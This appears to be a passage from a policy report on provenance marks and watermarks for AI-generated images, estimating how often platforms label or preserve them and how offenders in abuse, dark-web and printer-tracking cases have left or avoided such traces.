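A watermark is the most likely of the three marks to remain in the picture, but a platform needs the right detector to find it. SynthID belongs to Google, and no platform in these tests says it looks for the Diffusers watermark, although that watermark's bits are public. For an open tool, $p$ for a watermark could therefore be zero on the screen even if it is high in the file.

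Maintainers could add a standard tag with very little work. Meta AI's image had only the unsigned IPTC tag, with the same "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" code that C2PA uses, and both Instagram and TikTok labelled it. Instagram might have recognised its parent company's image in some other way, but TikTok could not have relied on that connection. Three uploads are thin evidence, though Pinterest had also read the tag in March.

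ComfyUI could write this tag by default without a key, a server or any change to the pixels. If its pictures did as well as the plain-metadata files in September, with 43% getting a label, and the earlier figures of $d = 0.8$ and $k = 0.95$ applied, then about a third of what indifferent users make at home and post would carry a label:

$$0.8 \times 0.95 \times 0.43 \approx 0.33$$

Anyone could add the tag to a genuine photograph, so it would be worthless as evidence of who made a file. It might also reduce $k$. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which people engaged less with posts that had AI labels, and users who lose an audience this way have a reason to look for a way to turn the tag off.

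### Messaging apps and sites with no interest in marks

Many pictures never pass through a public feed. Messaging apps commonly compress pictures sent as photos, which would remove metadata, although some also let people send the original file. If messages are end-to-end encrypted, the operator's servers can't decrypt the picture, so only the app on the recipient's phone could read a mark or add a label.

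The chat platform Discord evidently leaves metadata intact in at least some files, since Marshall's scan found ComfyUI metadata in attachments there. The pictures had no label, but anyone who saved one could read how its maker produced it.

A picture may also go through several services before it reaches the person it harms. If each service preserves a mark with probability $r$, the mark survives $n$ services with probability $r^n$. Metadata that survives each service half the time would have a 12.5% chance of surviving three, and a watermark that survives each one 95% of the time would have an 86% chance.

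Websites that share abusive or fraudulent material have no reason to read marks, and they may want to remove them because a mark might help investigators find their users. The EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties, including the expectation that platforms consider labelling deepfakes, on services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, so those duties don't apply to small forums.

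The coverage formula should therefore use a separate $p$ for each group, because a determined misuser can pick a place where nobody will read the mark. Someone else may later copy the picture to a large platform, but by then the metadata will probably be gone, so only a watermark could produce a label.

### Estimates of $p$

The ranges below are rough, and the ones for open tools rest on very little direct evidence.

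| Mark and route | Share labelled on the platform | Share still in the file |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA from a large company, large social platform | 0.4–0.75 | 0–0.1 |
| Standard plain tag, large social platform | 0.2–0.5 | 0–0.1 |
| ComfyUI's own text, large social platform | Below 0.05 | 0–0.1 |
| ComfyUI's own text, Discord attachment | 0 | 0.5–1 |
| SynthID watermark, large social platform | Depends on whether the platform has a detector | 0.8–1 |
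| Any metadata, site that shares harmful material | 0 | 0–1, depending on whether the site re-encodes files |

The worked example used $p = 0.4$. If a label counts as a readable mark, that now looks reasonable, or slightly low, for pictures from large hosted services. The same value is much too high for pictures from today's open tools on the same platforms. With $d = 0.8$ and $k = 0.95$, a $p$ of 0.05 gives coverage of under 4% for ComfyUI's metadata among indifferent users.

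### Growing adoption and the meaning of absence

Supporters of C2PA can point to steady progress. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026 (The News International, *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling*, 2026). In October, the British government announced that it was testing credentials on some of its own content (Government Communications, *Content Credentials*). The share of news images with credentials rose about sixfold between May and November. California's ban on knowingly stripping provenance data, which starts in January, could raise $p$ more than anything the platforms have done voluntarily.

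C2PA adoption no longer looks stuck, but it is still very low. Sceptics had a strong case when PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) complained that basically no photographs online had the metadata. The rise on news sites started from a handful of images, so a few publishers changing their settings could account for all of it. Getting from 0.54% to half of all images would take between six and seven doublings, which would be after 2032 if the share doubled every year.

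It is unclear whether credentials could ever become common enough for their absence to look suspicious. Susser and colleagues think this would require marks on genuine content, a fairly stable, centralised set of platforms that all preserve and read the metadata, and participants who are not trying to defeat the system. Goedecke also thinks C2PA needs far wider adoption to work, and concludes that governments should require it.

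Signing more photographs at the camera would not be enough, because genuine pictures lose their credentials on the same platforms as fakes. If 90% of new photographs were signed and one credential in ten reached the viewer, 91% of those photographs would still arrive without one. Preservation would have to improve at least as much as signing, and photographs taken before cameras could sign them would remain unsigned.

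A missing credential could become meaningful sooner where one organisation controls the whole route from creation to publication. If the British government signed all its official videos and published them only on sites that preserve credentials, an unsigned video there would deserve suspicion. A newspaper could insist on signed originals from its photographers. Neither arrangement would make an unmarked picture from an open tool suspicious in an ordinary social media feed, where nearly everything else is unmarked too.

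## Cases of misuse and the traces left behind

The platform tests tracked files that researchers had marked and posted openly, but people who intend harm choose their own tools. A default-on mark could deter some of them, expose the careless ones, or help convict people the police had already caught by other means.

### Which tools offenders choose

The most detailed public evidence concerns child sexual abuse material. *Harm without limits* (2026) comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose analysts assess such material and try to get it removed. In 2025 they judged 8,029 AI-made images and videos to be realistic depictions of child sexual abuse. They found 3,443 AI-made videos that year, up from 13 in 2024. Reports containing realistic AI-made material rose from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*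 (2026).

The charity calls open-source systems "the tool of choice" for offenders who generate this material, because they run locally and have no meaningful moderation, but it doesn't give a percentage. Its analysts counted 202 custom models on one dark web forum in December 2025. Some of these forums warn members not to use cloud services to generate the material and ban those who try, because a provider might keep data that identifies them.

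The rise in videos is consistent with heavy use of open tools. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025. It also warns that the count depends on where analysts look and what the public reports, so the increase doesn't show what share of the videos came from open models.

Forum members probably care more about anonymity than most offenders do. Experts and officials told NBC News, for *The AI child exploitation crisis is here*, that offenders also exploit loopholes in AI systems and use ready-made platforms. The Internet Watch Foundation reproduces an advert on the ordinary web in which a seller asks for better "AI image platforms", suggesting the seller relied on hosted services. It also describes a 2023 case in Spain in which 20 girls came forward as victims of "nudify" apps,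 which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Eleven boys had helped make or share the pictures. In South Korea, where deepfake abuse spread through more than 200 schools and universities in 2024, over 80% of those arrested were teenagers.

Teenagers who use an app to make fake nudes of a classmate are closer to indifferent users than to determined misusers, and they might well leave a provenance mark in place. But their images would carry a mark from an open interface such as ComfyUI only if the app's maker had built on that interface and kept the mark. Someone who runs a business like that has little reason to keep it.

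Local open tools therefore seem to dominate among offenders who discuss how to stay anonymous, while hosted apps matter more in schools. None of these sources gives the split across all offenders, and none of the figures covers fraud. Fraudsters may choose differently, since a hosted service's records are less of a risk to someone using a stolen account.

### Evidence after arrest

*United States v. Anderegg* shows that police can find someone who generates images at home. In the *Government's Brief in Support of Detention* (2024), the Department of Justice alleged that the defendant, a software engineer in Wisconsin, ran Stable Diffusion on his own laptop with a separate interface and add-ons made by other users. Police found more than 13,000 AI-made images on the laptop. According to the brief, hundreds and possibly thousands of them were sexual images of young children.

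The police traced him through Instagram, not through a provenance mark. In October 2023 he allegedly sent images to a 15-year-old on Instagram and explained that he had made them with Stable Diffusion. Instagram reported the messages, and two tips reached the Wisconsin police in November through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Information from Instagram then led the police to his home internet connection, and they searched the home in February 2024. A mark that provided all three grades of traceability would have added almost nothing, because he had allegedly already said that the images were AI-made and which tool he had used, and his Instagram account identified him.

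A mark in the files might have added more if the messages had been encrypted. According to the brief, Instagram would then probably have detected nothing, and only the recipient could have reported the messages. Police would still have had the name of the sender's account, but the mark could have been useful if they had been unable to trace the sender through that account.

Prosecutors also had the defendant's prompts, which they cited as evidence of what he meant to depict. The brief states that the prompts came from the laptop but doesn't identify the files. The interface may have written the prompts into each picture, as ComfyUI does, or they may have come from a log or a saved note. The Department of Justice's announcement of the arrest doesn't identify the source either. The department's account of another case, in which a jury convicted a repeat offender named Prater, mentions text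 prompts but no metadata.

No published prosecution seems to cite metadata inside a generated file as evidence, though investigators may use it without saying so. Cellebrite, which sells software for examining seized phones and computers, advises investigators to look in image files for JUMBF containers, which C2PA uses to store its manifests.

Metadata could matter most in showing who made a picture. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, a US district court has ruled that the Constitution may protect private possession of AI-made abuse images, but not their production. A case could then depend on whether the owner of a laptop generated a picture or downloaded it. The prompt and settings that ComfyUI saves in a picture would not settle this alone, because they can remain in the file when someone else downloads it. Investigators would have to match them to models and folders on the seized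 machine. The charity also reports that custom models sometimes contain the file names or captions of the pictures used to train them, which might connect a model to one person's collection, though offenders can often remove this information.

Proof that a picture is AI-made would also help. The charity's analysts can often recognise a synthetic image only because they know the victim and know the event never happened. A trustworthy mark could save police from investigating an assault that didn't take place. But a false AI mark on a genuine photograph could leave a child without help, so police could not safely close a case on the basis of an unsigned tag.

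### Why case files overstate carelessness

Court records describe people who left enough traces for police to find them. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 offenders are careless and that police catch 40% of them, but only 2% of the other 950. Police would arrest 20 careless offenders and 19 careful ones, so about half of the case files would describe careless people, although they make up only 5% of offenders. An estimate of $k_g$ for determined misusers based on these files would be far too high.

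The careless step also need not involve the tool. Prosecutors in the Anderegg case called the defendant "extremely technologically savvy", and a search of his home in 2020 had led to no charges. He came to the authorities' attention again because he sent pictures to a stranger on a service that checked messages. *Illuminating the Dark Web* describes a similar case, in which a Harvard student sent a false bomb threat from a disposable email address through the anonymity software Tor. The FBI identified him within two days because he had connected to Tor through the university's own wireless network.

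### Location data on dark-web markets

Dark-web markets offer a way around this bias, because researchers could also examine the listings of sellers whom police never caught. Sellers of drugs and other illegal goods usually photographed their own stock. Phones and many cameras can store a photo's location in its metadata, so a seller who left this default unchanged might publish a home address.

*Illuminating the Dark Web* searched an archive of 83 markets and 40 related forums, saved between 2013 and 2015. It checked 7,522,284 image files for coordinates and found them in 2,276. Many of these came from repeat copies of the same listing, and only 229 were distinct photographs.

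Wang (2018), in *Photo-based Vendor Re-identification on Darknet Marketplaces using Deep Neural Networks*, counted sellers instead, using three large markets from the same archive.

| What the researchers counted | Sample | Number found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct photographs with coordinates, leaving out the Evolution market | 223,471 | 187 | 0.08% |
| Sellers with camera metadata in at least one photograph | 7,641 | 1,604 | 21% |
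| Sellers whose metadata revealed a location | 7,641 | 112 | 1.5% |

The first row leaves out Evolution because the researchers couldn't count its distinct photographs. The share of sellers who revealed a location is much larger than the share of photographs that did, because a seller posts many photographs and only one of them has to reveal a location.

In the coverage formula, the 0.08% is roughly $d \times k \times p$ for people with a strong reason to hide. Some cameras never recorded a location, some sellers deleted it and some markets removed it, and the figures don't show how much each cause contributed. The result still supports a very low value for determined misusers, close to the bottom of the earlier range.

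The count also depends on how thoroughly someone looks. In *Finding location metadata in large "dark market" datasets*, Boyce (2015) cited a blogger who had found about 37 such photographs among hundreds of thousands. Those 37 were a sixth of the later total.

A seller could have planted false coordinates, but the pattern of results makes this unlikely in most cases. The researchers often found five to ten photographs taken within a few metres of each other, typically around a home, and some of these clusters included listings from several markets. This suggests that a few sellers were consistently careless, which is more useful to an investigator than the same number of slips spread across many people.

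Market operators stopped most of the leaks. *Illuminating the Dark Web* found 963 files with coordinates from the Agora market up to 18 March 2014 and none after that date, and inferred that its administrators had started removing the coordinates. Wang reports that Agora started removing photo metadata in June 2014 and Evolution in March. Whichever date is right for Agora, the operators protected every seller, including those who had never thought about metadata.

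The researchers concluded that regular searches for coordinates would be an inefficient way to police the markets. Wang got further without any metadata, working on the idea that sellers have recognisable habits as photographers, such as their backgrounds and camera angles. To test this, Wang split each seller's photographs into two sets and trained a neural network to match them. It matched at least 97% of sellers correctly, or 87–93% when Wang removed photographs that sellers had used more than once. The tests covered only sellers with enough photographs, and the method links accounts without identifying the people behind them. Applied to the real markets, with manual checks, it found 715 pairs of accounts on different markets that appeared to belong to the same seller, and 23 such pairs on the same market.

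Generated pictures may reveal habits too, in their subjects and style, but Wang's results came from cameras and may not carry over.

### Printer tracking dots

Many colour laser printers add a pattern of tiny yellow dots, invisible to the naked eye, to every page. According to TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018), the pattern encodes the manufacturer, the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. It is the closest older equivalent to a default-on watermark that can lead to a person.

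Tracing a printed document to the printer's owner requires outside records. *Automatic Counterfeit Protection System Code Classification*, by van Beusekom, Schreyer and Breuel, explains that a licensed laboratory extracts the code from a suspicious document and sends it to the manufacturer, which looks up the printer's owner in its database. An open image generator has no serial number or sales records, so even a perfect copy of the printer's dot code would not identify the user unless users registered.

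Outsiders can partly trace a printed page without the manufacturer's help. Van Beusekom and colleagues wrote a program that measures the spacing of the dots, which narrows a page down to a class of printers. It measured the vertical spacing correctly on 61 of 67 test pages (91%). Poor printing and patterns that covered only part of a page caused some of the errors.

The makers never announced the system, and outsiders had to work out what the dots meant. *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* describes how the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, read the code of one Xerox range by comparing test pages sent in by supporters. EFF also published a list of about 200 printer models, and testers or manufacturers had confirmed dots on roughly two thirds of them. Some models without visible dots may use another kind of code. EFF has stopped updating the list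 and now advises people to assume that all recent colour laser printers are traceable.

The Dresden researchers examined 1,286 prints from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers. According to Sophos News (2018), they found four tracking-dot pattern formats and released a program that can read the dots or make them meaningless. The Register's *German researchers defeat printers' doc-tracking dots* (2018) explains that the method adds more dots to the page because the existing ones are hard to remove. The researchers wanted to protect whistleblowers.

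The best-known case also involves a whistleblower. Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked a classified document, and a published copy showed the dots. TU Dresden's article says the dots reportedly led to her identification and conviction, whereas Sophos News says they may have been one of many clues. Sophos News's account is safer, because the dots identify a machine and a time, and an employer would still need to know who had used that machine.

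Printer tracking dots could help catch people for years because few users knew about them and owners couldn't easily change the code inside their printers. An open-source tool has neither advantage because its code is public and editable.

### Deterrence and the move to unmarked tools

In *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms*, Guan, Arosemena and colleagues (2026) propose hiding a signed user identifier in each AI-generated picture. Investigators would decode it only if a classifier had flagged the post as harmful. They suggest that the chance of being traced may deter misuse. Their experiments test whether the identifier survives changes to the picture, but do not test whether it deters misuse.

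The forum bans are better evidence that the fear of being traced affects behaviour. However, members who obey the bans avoid the cloud service and keep committing the offence with local tools. None of these sources compares counterfeiting before and after printers began adding the dots, so it is unclear whether the dots deterred anyone.

Deterrence and detection also need opposite conditions. A mark can deter only people who know about it, and it catches mainly people who don't.

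Avoiding a marked tool can be as easy as choosing a different printer. As far as EFF knows, printers that don't use laser or similar technology do not deliberately encode their serial numbers. Van Beusekom and colleagues cite a 2004 study of counterfeit banknotes made on colour inkjet printers. The counterfeiters may have chosen inkjets only because they were cheap, so this doesn't prove that tracking dots drove them away from laser printers, but the dots could not have caught them.

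For open image generators, switching tools has surprisingly little effect on coverage, because the people who switch would mostly have removed the mark anyway. Suppose that an informed misuser either strips the mark, with slip rate $\varepsilon$, or moves to an unmarked tool. Using the earlier symbols, with $u$ for the share of the group's outputs made by people who don't know about the mark, coverage before any losses in distribution is

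$$C_{\text{strip}} = d\,[u\,k_I + (1-u)\,\varepsilon], \qquad C_{\text{switch}} = d\,u\,k_I$$

If ComfyUI added a default watermark, so that $d$ was 0.65, the earlier invented values ($u = 0.1$, $k_I = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$) would give coverage of 7.3% if informed misusers stripped the mark and 6.2% if they switched. The difference comes from the 2% of outputs on which they would forget to strip the mark.

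Switching from a hosted service to a local tool matters more, because the police lose the provider's account records and the provider loses the chance to refuse a request. For now, the offender also has to use a less capable model. The Internet Watch Foundation cites an estimate that open models are several months behind commercial ones, and experts who expect the gap to narrow. As it does, offenders will have more reason to leave hosted services if only those services mark output and keep records. Default-on marking in new open tools would do little to change this, because people can keep running older versions on their own computers, as the prosecutors in the Anderegg case pointed out.
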